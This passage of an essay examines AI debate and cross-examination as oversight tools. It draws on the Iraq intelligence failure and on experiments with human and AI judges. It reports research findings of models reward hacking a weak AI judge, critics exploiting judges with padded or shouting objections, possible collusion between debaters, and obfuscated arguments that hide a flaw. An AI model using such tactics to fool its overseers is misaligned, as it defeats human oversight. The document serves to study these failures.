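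The Iraq Survey Group later agreed about the rockets, but it was puzzled that Iraq had asked foreign suppliers for such precise tubes when, shortly before the war, it had accepted cruder ones of its own making. The most likely explanation was that engineers afraid of a demanding boss had tightened the specifications to appear to be solving the rocket's accuracy problems.

### Finding the flaw and still losing

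The Energy Department's specialists had identified a rocket that matched the tubes 17 months before the estimate. In the terms of debate, they had narrowed the dispute to a leaf, a claim a judge can check directly. An official with no training in physics could have compared the first two columns of the table in a minute and seen that the tubes suited a rocket Iraq already made. The official would still have had to judge what Iraq intended, but the comparison would have removed the CIA's main reason for ruling out rockets.

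The Energy Department's analysts lost the argument partly because they couldn't address senior officials directly. The CIA wrote the President's daily briefing and controlled much of what senior officials read. Between July 2001 and July 2002 it produced at least nine more papers on the tubes. Analysts at other agencies never saw most of them and so couldn't respond. The WMD Commission reports that the CIA did tell senior policymakers about the disagreement. But the Energy Department had to rely on its opponents to describe its case. George Tenet, who ran the CIA and oversaw the other intelligence agencies, told senators that he hadn't heard of the dispute until September 2002.

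The CIA also treated evidence against its theory as evidence for it. Iraq had hidden a nuclear program before 1991, so when Iraqis explained that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. This put the burden of proof on anyone who doubted the theory. The CIA's nuclear analysts later admitted that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its program.

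The Energy Department also weakened its own case by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, even though it rejected the tubes as evidence. It cited other purchases and a report that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. No other agency had given that report much weight, and it turned out to be based on forged documents. One of the department's analysts denied that there had been political pressure, but conceded that the department hadn't wanted to say just before a war that Iraq was not rebuilding.

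The 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs stated that most agencies agreed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, although their reasons contradicted each other. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency wouldn't have reached that conclusion without the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy. The Energy Department, which didn't think the tubes were meant for centrifuges, relied on other evidence that those agencies thought too thin. Anyone who trusted the Energy Department about the tubes and the CIA about everything else should have concluded that the case failed. An official who only counts how many advisers accept a conclusion can miss this, so he should ask each of them which steps in the argument they would need to reach it.

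The affair was an error, and nobody has proved that it was deliberate obfuscation. Both inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had shaped the analysts' judgments. Senator Jay Rockefeller later criticized how politicians used the intelligence, accusing the administration of presenting unsubstantiated claims as fact in a statement quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. The argument about the tubes wasn't obfuscated in the strict sense, since the honest side could say exactly which step was false. Better rules for finding flaws would not have helped the Energy Department, which needed a judge who would listen to both sides.

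### Sources that nobody can question

Security assessments do worse than regulatory analyses on the questions that measure exposure, mainly because of secrecy. Anyone checking a regulatory analysis can look up how long a filter lasts. But the CIA had doubts about two of the main sources on Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories and didn't share those doubts with most biological-weapons analysts at other agencies. Even if those analysts were as able as the CIA's, they had no way to find the flaw.

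United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no weapons work at a vaccine institute that the estimate had listed as a suspected production site. Like adviser B's accounts of similar plants, this was good evidence against the conclusion, but the inspectors couldn't tell which secret report was wrong. American analysts attributed the result to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception.

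Even full access to the files has limits when the source is a person. B can rerun an economic model, but the foreign service that handled Curveball wouldn't let Americans question him until 2004. Some CIA analysts saw warnings about his reliability and went on believing him. Allied services also exchanged reports without identifying their sources, so several governments could rely on the same person and think they were confirming one another.

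It is seldom possible to tell from the outcome that an assessment was bad. Iraq is an exception because investigators could search the country after the invasion. If A warns of an attack on a port, the official pays for more guards, and no attack comes, the warning may have been false or the guards may have deterred the attackers.

An AI opponent with the right clearance could reduce this exposure. The Senate inquiry took about a dozen staff a year and more than 200 interviews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. The staff collected more than 45,000 pages. An AI system could read those pages in hours and trace each judgment back to the raw reports, which is most of the work of exposing layering. It would miss anything nobody wrote down, and it might miss facts in files that seem unrelated to the question, such as the schedule that showed how often satellites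 were photographing Iraq's depots.

This works only if the official insists that A and B have equal access to sources. If A can cite a source that B may not examine, A can put the false step there. The official could refuse to count any step that relies on such a source, but this would sometimes exclude the best evidence.

### Putting numbers on "likely"

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, requires American intelligence analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider other explanations. If an argument depends on an assumption, analysts must say so and explain what would follow if it were wrong. The directive also defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%.

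Numerical ranges help readers interpret probability terms only if readers see them. Wintle and colleagues tested this with 924 people in *Verbal Probabilities* (2019). Readers' understanding of the terms matched the official meaning 32% of the time when they saw only the words, and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets next to each word. Putting the ranges in a separate table that readers could click on helped little.

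It is also hard to tell whether a paper meets the standards. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people use the directive's criteria to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly, even after training, so an official won't learn much by asking one aide whether an assessment meets the standards. The average of several raters was reliable, and the researchers recommended using at least three.

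Analysts who give numbers can be quite accurate. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them good and, if anything, too cautious. But researchers can only score forecasts whose outcomes become known, which leaves out many claims about what a secretive government is hiding. None of these studies tested whether the directive has made assessments more accurate.

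The Iraq estimate gave its nuclear judgment "moderate confidence" and its biological one "high confidence", and it included the agencies' dissents, so a requirement to state confidence would not have prevented its errors. The directive's probability ranges don't prevent layering either. Four independent steps that are each "likely" have between a 9% and a 41% chance of all being right, but an official can calculate this only if the paper includes all four.

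The rule about assumptions is more useful. If the CIA had written that it would withdraw its nuclear judgment if the tubes turned out to be for rockets, readers would have known what to ask the Energy Department. A dishonest adviser can get around this rule by listing every assumption except the false one. B can then supply the missing assumption if B has seen the file and the official lets B speak.

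## How well non-experts judge between rival advisers

The Energy Department's specialists were right about the aluminum tubes but still lost the argument. Debate helps an official only if judges who hear both sides usually pick the right one. Researchers measure how often they do by using questions whose answers the researchers know but the judges don't.

Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In the standard version, they assign that answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%, no better than guessing.

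The first clear successes came from reading tests, in which the judge has to answer a question about a story that only the debaters have read. The debaters can show the judge genuine quotations from it. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an experiment in which members of New York University's debate team were the debaters, and judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters were AI systems tuned to be persuasive, and non-expert human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time.

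Those judges were missing a document, and a debater could show them the relevant sentence, much as adviser B gets the official to open the filter's data sheet. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Some of the gain therefore probably came from finding evidence rather than from judging arguments better. B has no comparable sentence to show the official when the argument is obfuscated.

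### People judging short debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on subjects few people know much about. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned American policy toward supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research.

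Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements. Each had three turns of at most 100 words, so a whole debate fitted on about two pages. The judges were members of the public recruited online. Each chose a statement and rated their confidence, read one debate, and then chose again. The experiment collected 507 decisions across five groups, including one for consultancy and two in which the judges also discussed the question with others.

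| What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then took a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted, with confident judges counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% is unlikely to be chance, but it partly reflects the judges' low initial accuracy. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of them to hold a false general belief about the topic, and this group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If they had ignored the debate and guessed at random the second time, they would still have gained 8.7 of the 16.3 points.

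The single adviser did more harm than the small drop in accuracy suggests, because it made judges more confident without making them more accurate. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after a debate. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in that analysis. Only about a quarter of judgments were made with that much confidence.

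Voting helped about as much as it would if judges made their mistakes independently. In that case, a majority of three judges who are each right 57.6% of the time would be right 61% of the time. To reach the 90% that Barnes and Christiano wanted from their physics debates, an official would need about 70 such judges, assuming a misleading debate wouldn't mislead most of them at once.

In the groups that met to discuss the question, accuracy rose from 52% before the debate to 63% after it, but the discussion that followed did not improve it further (62%). An official with four aides would do better to collect their votes separately than to rely on a meeting.

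### An adviser that is usually right

Standard consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the adviser is wrong half the time, and few officials would keep such an adviser. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, used a more realistic baseline, in which the AI system gives its own best answer. They asked 192 people difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could consult an early version of GPT-3.5, and half also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

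Those who read both arguments got 73% right, and those who didn't got 69%. The model alone got 75%, so people would have done at least as well by accepting its answers. The arguments were single statements from an old model, and a full debate between current models might do better. But the model's own accuracy is the right comparison for an official whose adviser is usually right, because a debate must then expose the adviser's occasional mistakes without leading the official to reject good advice.

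Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to check long answers from GPT-4 by searching online. After searching, the freelancers were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Half of them also had a list of questions from the model to guide their research, but they did no better overall than the other half.

### AI systems as judges

An official short of time could ask a third AI system to read the debate and recommend a winner. Elasky and colleagues tested such judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison group, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

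In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers added mathematics problems. The critic raised the judge's accuracy by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in five of eight combinations of models and subjects, and made no clear difference in the other three. Judges improved mostly by rejecting more wrong answers. In the three pairs of models that improved in the original experiments, the share of wrong solutions that judges endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct ones about as often as before.

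Elasky and colleagues describe a minimum level of ability below which debate doesn't help a judge. In their more precise explanation, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. Judges that failed tended to summarize the two sides instead. This pattern fits all five pairs of models in the paper, but that is a small sample.

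Even judges that benefited may have been deferring to the critic. One judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong, although the critic was probably wrong on the harder problems. Deferring works well if the critic is honest. These critics were free to agree with the proposer, which led one commenter to call the method "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Adviser B, however, argues against A whether or not A is right, so an official can't safely defer to B.

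Once the judge had seen a solution and one critique, rebuttals added almost nothing. An official might reasonably start with one adviser's analysis and a single written reply from the rival, at least on questions where the rival can say what is wrong with the analysis.

Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges. When the judges were not told to hold particular beliefs, reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Many of the models already knew the answers, so they could learn little from the debaters but could still be misled.

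When Carro and colleagues required a panel of three AI judges, all copies of one model, to agree on a verdict, accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion. When the copies were allowed to disagree, a lone judge with the right answer switched to a wrong one more often than a lone judge with a wrong answer switched to the right one. The reverse was true in panels of different models. A ministry that uses several copies of one model as judges should therefore count their votes before they discuss the case.

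### Advisers trained to win

All these debaters were following instructions. A system that training has rewarded for winning may behave differently, because it can learn the judge's weaknesses.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's approval is the reward. The judge was a weaker model, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure how many solutions were correct. When the judge saw only the solution, its approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. The model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept.

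Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, the same model rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the true answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed close to its peak instead of falling as training continued. This stability matters for policy questions, where there are no known answers to show when training has gone too far.

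The critic soon began exploiting the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues got their good results only after limiting critiques to 150 words. In a blog post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the critic still wrote in bold and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They worry that the limit may also cut out objections worth hearing.

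Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, in which the solutions got better but the critic learned to win with baseless objections. Kenton and colleagues can tolerate some of this because they discard the critic after training and keep only the model that writes solutions. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues the case whatever the facts, and accept that it may lie. But an official hearing a debate about one rule has to act on what the critic says, so for the official, the method fails when a baseless objection sounds convincing.

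Selecting the answer a judge finds most convincing can reduce accuracy even without training. The research group Arcadia Alignment had a model write many solutions to each of 28 difficult problems, then picked the ones a weaker AI judge rated highest. On programming problems, stronger selection made the chosen solution less likely to be correct, but adding a critic removed this effect. On logic puzzles, selecting for the judge's approval improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic.

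Arcadia Alignment noticed another problem that an honest adviser would face. Its critics had no private space to think, so they often announced and withdrew several flaws before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them.

Two advisers could also work together to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate gives a reliable signal only if both AI systems try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned systems could collude instead. Most experiments can't detect this collusion because the researchers tell each debater which side to take.

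### Does length persuade?

A long analysis might win simply because it is long. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had AI systems debate who was guilty in four short detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to be wordier, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or rely on information from earlier in the debate. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit.

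Taken together, the four tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. They worked for both the right and the wrong side. Extra words had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but the interval ran from slightly below zero to 22.3, so the result isn't statistically significant on its own. The wordier speeches also contained an additional reason, and judges may have been responding to that.

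The 8.6 points are probably more than such tricks usually achieve, because Liu and colleagues first showed every rewritten debate to six AI judges and kept only the debates that moved at least one judge toward the rewritten side and none away from it.

The DeepMind study's results with its critic are stronger evidence that length can sway a judge, but that judge was an AI system. Neither experiment used anything like a policy analysis of several hundred pages. Officials may respond differently to such a document than to a long speech, since most will see only its summary. Its length might make them suspicious, or it might impress them, as the WMD Commission thought the length of the 90-page Iraq estimate did.

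Speaking order may matter more than length. Liu and colleagues' judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories was argued in only one order, so the two in which the wrong side went first may just have been harder. An official can easily avoid any effect of speaking order by asking both advisers for written cases at the same time, as Carro and colleagues did with their debaters.

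Only 30% of judges correctly identified which side had used a trick, and they were less likely to choose that side (48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges). Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. People who think carefully may be more likely to look at physical evidence, so telling an official to do so might help less than these figures suggest.

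### What nobody has tested

These experiments provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Their debates were short, and each question had a known answer. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because the subject was unfamiliar, and that they didn't require long chains of reasoning. None of the debaters made a long argument containing a flaw that neither side could find.

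Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate, made a similar complaint in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), his post with Brown-Cohen. He wrote that experiments since the original work had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem." Suppose judges are normally right 90% of the time, but one debate in 20 contains an obfuscated argument that always fools them. Their accuracy falls to 85.5%. Researchers would need about 830 debates with this share of obfuscated arguments, and another 830 with none, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Carro and colleagues had a total of 507 decisions across their five groups.

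Beth Barnes argued in the same discussion for fewer, deeper tests, in which well-trained judges study each debate closely and the target for accuracy is high, as in the physics debates. A high target also suits officials, because knowing that a method is better than consultancy helps them little if it still fails two times in five.

The newer work, including Guan and Hou's experiment with small models, doesn't fill this gap. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case for debate, has proposed a promising set of questions. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge, who can't see it, would have to decide whether the proof uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different, valid proof, so checking its steps wouldn't show that the debater was lying.

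Debate also relies on the judge to assess the last small step correctly, and the evidence that judges can do this is mixed. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

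Predictable errors are worse than random ones because a debater can exploit them. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if judges always found gloomy claims improbable. The debater who chooses how to split the argument could then steer toward steps the judge will get wrong. Irving agreed that systematic bias could defeat the method before the debate rules had any effect. If an official tends to believe engineers over accountants, a dishonest adviser can arrange for an engineer's word to settle the dispute.

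### How officials read evidence

The people in these experiments were mostly members of the public. Officials have more practice with evidence, but they also have policies to defend.

In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), the economists Banuri, Dercon and Gauri asked staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid ministry to interpret a small table of numbers. The table showed either whether a skin cream worked or whether minimum-wage laws reduced poverty. The numbers were the same in both versions, but staff read them less accurately when the table was about the minimum wage and contradicted their own views. So even if B reduces the boiler dispute to one table, an official who already favors the rule may misread it.

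In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville showed policymakers, aid practitioners and researchers the results of program evaluations. Participants changed their minds more for good news than for bad, and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. An adviser who confidently estimated $400 million in net benefits would therefore have an advantage over one who honestly replied that the figure could be anything from a large gain to a small loss.

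Toma and Bell found in 2024 that US federal policymakers' valuations of programs responded only weakly to how much good the programs did, for example to how many people they reached. Showing the policymakers two programs side by side made them more sensitive to these differences, and so did converting total costs into a yearly cost per person affected. Both aids would be easy to add to a debate. The official could require A and B to fill in the same one-page table, with costs per boiler and benefits per person, before they begin to argue.

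Banuri and colleagues also found that discussion among colleagues could reduce some of these biases, whereas it did not help the judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment. This may be because a colleague can settle a question about a table by pointing to the right row, but can't settle a claim that nobody in the room knows much about. An official could apply both findings by having aides vote separately on who won the debate, then meet only to check how each of them read the figures.

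## Does cross-examination help?

An official who can't check an analysis can still have its author questioned. In cross-examination, one adviser questions the other about statements the other has made and shows the answers to the official. Courts have long cross-examined human witnesses. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI designed a version for AI debate that questions a copy of the debater as it was when it made the statement, which courts can't do with a human witness.

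### Questioning a frozen copy

Whenever debater A made a statement, the system saved a copy of A that B could question later. The copy had no information about what happened in between, so it couldn't tell which part of the argument B was attacking. Barnes and colleagues limited each question and each answer to 200 characters. B could ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. The questioning happened outside the main debate, so it took none of the judge's time until B showed an answer.

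Barnes and colleagues wanted to stop debaters from changing what their words meant. In one of their examples, a dishonest debater has to defend the claim that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four. She says that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". That is true only if the range includes 5, in which case she has counted 5 twice. Her opponent asks a copy of her what "between" means. The copy answers that the range starts above 5, which leaves only 7.

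The word "cost" can cause the same trouble in an impact analysis. Suppose this time that the boiler owners will spend $600 million a year, as A says, but their plants will also lose $500 million a year of output during the shutdowns that the filters require. A writes that the rule costs $600 million, and then that benefits of $1,000 million make it worthwhile. B asks the copy of A from the first statement whether the $600 million includes lost output.

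- If the copy says no, B accepts the figure and attacks the conclusion, because the full cost is $1,100 million.
- If the copy says yes, B attacks the figure, because the owners' bills alone come to $600 million.
- If the copy says only that the figure covers "all relevant costs", B rephrases the question and then shows the official that A won't answer. A can hardly go on using the figure as the full cost.

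Answering at random doesn't help A either. If the copies say yes half the time and no half the time, and B asks ten times, B has a 99.8% chance of getting both answers to show the official. If they give the rarer answer only a tenth of the time, B's chance is still 65%. But repeated questioning can also hurt an honest witness. If one honest answer in 50 is a slip, a dishonest opponent who asks ten times has an 18% chance of getting a slip to show the official. An official should therefore insist on seeing all ten answers.

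Barnes and colleagues thought the rule helped in practice, but worried about how AI systems would learn to play under it. A dishonest debater's copies have to agree with one another while staying unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of players, where partners lose unless they make the same move. All four players think alike and nobody can confer in secret, so opponents can predict any method partners use to coordinate. The researchers suspected that this game has no stable best strategy, which could make training behave strangely.

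### A larger class of questions

In theory, cross-examination makes debate much more powerful. Barnes and colleagues proved that it extends what a weak judge can settle from PSPACE, the memory-limited class in the 2018 theorem, to NEXP. NEXP covers questions where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check step by step, even if the proof is exponentially long. For a question 100 characters long, the proof might have 2¹⁰⁰ lines, more than anyone could write down.

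Suppose Alice claims that every point in a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points can be colored red, green or blue so that no two joined points match. A short formula determines which points are joined, but she can't write the coloring out. Instead, Bob names two joined points, and the judge asks one copy of Alice for the color of the first and another copy for the color of the second. A single Alice who heard both questions could name two different colors, but the copies can't confer, so they have to answer from a coloring that Alice fixed in advance. If no valid coloring exists, hers must give some pair of joined points the same color, and Bob can name that pair.

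The theorem assumes Bob has unlimited computing power, which he needs to find one clash among more than 10³⁰ points. The results in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which ranks proposals by the questions they can settle, also assume optimal play. Barnes and Christiano found that debate with realistic debaters is limited to the much smaller class MA, and this limit applies with or without cross-examination.

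In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a smaller gain that does hold for debaters with ordinary computing power. If the debaters search a long calculation for an error by repeatedly halving it, the judge has to read a description of its state at each midpoint, which for a climate model could be millions of numbers. With cross-examination, A can write out the whole calculation and B can point to one entry, so the judge reads only that entry and the few others it depends on. This works only if A is able to write everything out and B is able to redo it.

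Cross-examination also lets a debate handle models that draw random shocks, which the 2018 halving method couldn't do. Suppose A's economic model gives a 40% chance of a recession in a certain year. A asks a separate copy of B for a number between 0 and 1, and B asks a separate copy of A for another. They add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the answers are 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3, which is below 0.4, so the simulated economy has a recession. Neither side can control the result, because neither copy knows the other's number.

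### A witness who doesn't know

Cross-examination works by making A commit to a meaning, but A can commit to every word of an obfuscated argument without weakening its position. In the formal logic argument with 1,024 leaves, one of which is false, every leaf has an exact meaning, and every copy of A will explain it in the same way. If B asks which leaf is false, A can truthfully answer that it doesn't know.

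Barnes played both sides of the debate about water squirting from two pipes. She could have predicted the answer to any question, but that didn't help her find the faulty step. She and Christiano say that cross-examination fixes ambiguity but that their rules don't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

A does lie once, when it claims that the rule brings net benefits. B could ask a fresh copy of A, which hasn't been told which side it is on, whether that claim is true. If the copy answers no, B has strong evidence to show the official. But if the official could rely on a fresh copy to answer honestly, there would be little need for a debate. A system that has learned to win debates may guess why someone is asking and give the answer that helps its side. The question is still worth asking because it takes little effort, but a "yes" is no reason to trust A's claim.

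Cross-examination does not solve the problem in general. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that conjunctive arguments need many checks even when the critic and judge can exchange unlimited messages with the advocate. For example, a 400-step analysis in which any error is fatal could have two versions, one with every step true and one with a single false step. If the advocate follows the same strategy in both, every question gets the same answer until somebody checks the false step. If the critic and judge can check only 20 steps, and the false one is the step they are least likely to check, they will reject the false version at most five percentage points more often than the true one.

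The proof applies to an adviser who does not know where the flaw is. An adviser who planted the flaw might behave differently when B's questions came close to it, so cross-examination could still expose that adviser.

### Questions worth asking anyway

B can't simply ask A for the flaw, but B can ask questions that narrow the search or tell the official how far to trust the conclusion:

- How did you reach this claim?
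- Which step are you least sure of?
- How likely is each step to be true?
- What would you conclude if this input changed?

Asking how A reached a claim works best on figures that have a source. In the original boiler debate, B could have asked before the meeting for the source of every figure and found the filter's actual lifespan in the data sheet. But the intermediate claims in an obfuscated argument may have no source that contradicts them.

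When a claim rests on reasoning, B can test whether A's explanation fits A's other answers. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a program that breaks a model's explanation into simple statements, writes yes-or-no questions whose answers should follow from them, and compares the expected answers with the model's. If A says it left out lost output because plants fit filters without stopping, one question might be whether a typical plant has to shut down to fit one. A "yes" would show that something is wrong with the explanation, but B would learn nothing new from a "no". Even if A made up the explanation for the debate, that wouldn't prove A dishonest, since honest debaters often have to do the same.

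If B asks A which step is weakest, A has a strong incentive to name a strong one. B can ask several copies of A to rank the steps separately. If they all rank the same few steps near the bottom, B should check those first. If the rankings disagree, A may be making them up, or it may consider the steps equally doubtful, as a debater who has made an obfuscated argument would.

Asking for probabilities gives the official more information. If A is 99% sure of a 400-step conjunctive analysis, and the steps are independent, then A must be about 99.9975% sure of a typical step. B can look for steps that nobody could be that sure about, which is much easier than finding one that is false. Finding such steps shows that A is overconfident, or that the analysis is too delicate for anyone to be 99% sure of it. An honest advocate with a long argument would also have trouble justifying that much confidence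 in each step, so the official should treat this result as a reason for caution rather than as proof that A is wrong.

Probabilities can also protect an honest critic. Suppose A's case rests on two claims, and B is sure that one of them is false but thinks each is 50% likely to be true. A can make B seem to concede a one in four chance that both are true, which would follow if the claims were independent. Barnes and Christiano suggest asking B how likely the second claim is if the first is true. B then answers that it has no chance, and the official can see that B's position is consistent.

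If B has the model behind an analysis, it can rerun it to see what happens when an input changes. Asking A what would change is more useful for written assessments, where A could otherwise invent an answer to suit the moment. American analysts, for example, explained away the UN inspectors' failure to find weapons work at an Iraqi vaccine institute. If an AI adviser had written that assessment, B could ask a copy from before the inspection how much an empty site would lower its confidence. If the copy says "a lot", A can't easily dismiss the result afterwards. If it says "not at all", the official learns that no inspection of that site could have counted against the claim. Neither answer shows which step is false, but both help the official judge the conclusion as a whole.

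### What AI experiments have tried

There is little direct evidence on whether cross-examination helps. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a large comparison of debate and consultancy, left debate with cross-examination for future work. Barnes and colleagues' experience came from human debaters, whom they couldn't copy, so they used substitutes. One was to go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side. Another was to have each debater's partner leave the room, return to read the debate only up to the disputed statement, and answer in the debater's place. They hadn't tested this second substitute when they published it.

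Experiments on simpler kinds of questioning suggest that a false claim can survive when the witness's other answers are consistent with it. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one language model, the examiner, questioned another, the witness, about a factual claim, asking six or seven questions on average. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the witness had also answered some of the questions falsely. Those answers seem to have fitted the claim, so the examiner found no contradiction. The models were far weaker than today's, and they were mistaken rather than lying. An obfuscated argument should be even harder to catch, because nearly all the witness's answers would be true.

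*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses a follow-up question to look for a gap between what a model says and what it believes. The researchers ask a complicated question whose answer depends on one missing link in a chain, then a simpler question that depends on the same link. They keep the model's earlier reasoning out of the second question because the model might otherwise notice and correct its mistake. B could do something similar only after suspecting a problem with the filter's life. B could then ask a fresh copy of A how long such filters usually last, without mentioning the rule.

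Carro and colleagues' human judges gained nothing from questioning a single adviser. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 had statistically indistinguishable accuracy after questioning one adviser and after a debate. The human judges knew little about the subject and had to think of the questions themselves. Under the OpenAI rules, an equally able opponent asks the questions, so the results apply more to an official who questions an adviser alone than to debates under those rules.

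In *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (May 2026), a former competitive debater proposed that AI debate borrow from American policy debate, where three minutes of cross-examination follow each opening speech and the closing speeches may not add new arguments. Two other former competitors who have worked on AI debate doubted that this would help much. They thought competitive debate was more useful as a warning about what happens when people optimize for winning. For example, many contestants now read aloud at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments.

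Researchers haven't combined cross-examination with the prover-estimator rules, under which the critic states probabilities instead of pointing to a flaw. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK AI Security Institute, includes the question of whether someone could restore counterarguments and cross-examination to those rules without letting obfuscated arguments win again.

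### Cross-examining the people behind a rule

Human hearings have a much longer record. The 1946 American law on how agencies make decisions, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, lets a party conduct whatever cross-examination is needed for "a full and true disclosure of the facts". This right applies only to formal hearings, as the opening clause in Counsel Stack's *5 U.S.C. § 556* makes clear, and agencies make most rules without one. US Legal Forms' *Cross Examination in Adjudicative Hearings* describes a 1982 case in which a federal appeals court held that the right isn't absolute even in a formal hearing. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1978 that judges generally can't make agencies add procedures that Congress didn't require.

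The EPA therefore repealed its vehicle-emissions standards without anyone having to answer questions under oath. Critics could object in writing to the unsourced $1 cut in the gasoline forecast, but they couldn't ask the person who chose that figure where it came from. They also didn't know whom to ask about the 30 pages from the White House budget office.

Formal hearings fell out of favor partly because of a dispute over peanut butter. The Food and Drug Administration wanted to set a minimum share of peanuts, and by 1961 it had settled on 90%, while manufacturers wanted 87%. According to the FDA's history, the hearing alone took twenty weeks and produced a transcript of nearly 8,000 pages. The agency kept the 90% minimum, and a court upheld it in 1970. *When Does It Stop Being Peanut Butter?* (Boyce, 2016) quotes President Carter's complaint in 1979 that the decision had taken 12 years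 and a record of more than 100,000 pages.

Questioning could not have settled that dispute, because everyone knew what was in the jars and disagreed about what should be called peanut butter. The agency's other cases were slow too. The law professor Robert Hamilton reported in 1972 that none of its 16 formal hearings over a decade had led to a rule in less than two years, and that the average was about four. Another law professor, Aaron Nielson, argued in *In Defense of Formal Rulemaking* (2014) that critics had given such cases too much weight, and that cross-examination may be worthwhile when a rule has very large effects.

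Some agencies still hold formal hearings. At a US Department of Agriculture hearing on raisins, a judge presided, witnesses testified in turn, and the reporter recorded which witness vouched for each of 35 exhibits. An official could easily copy that last practice by requiring one named adviser to answer for each figure in an analysis.

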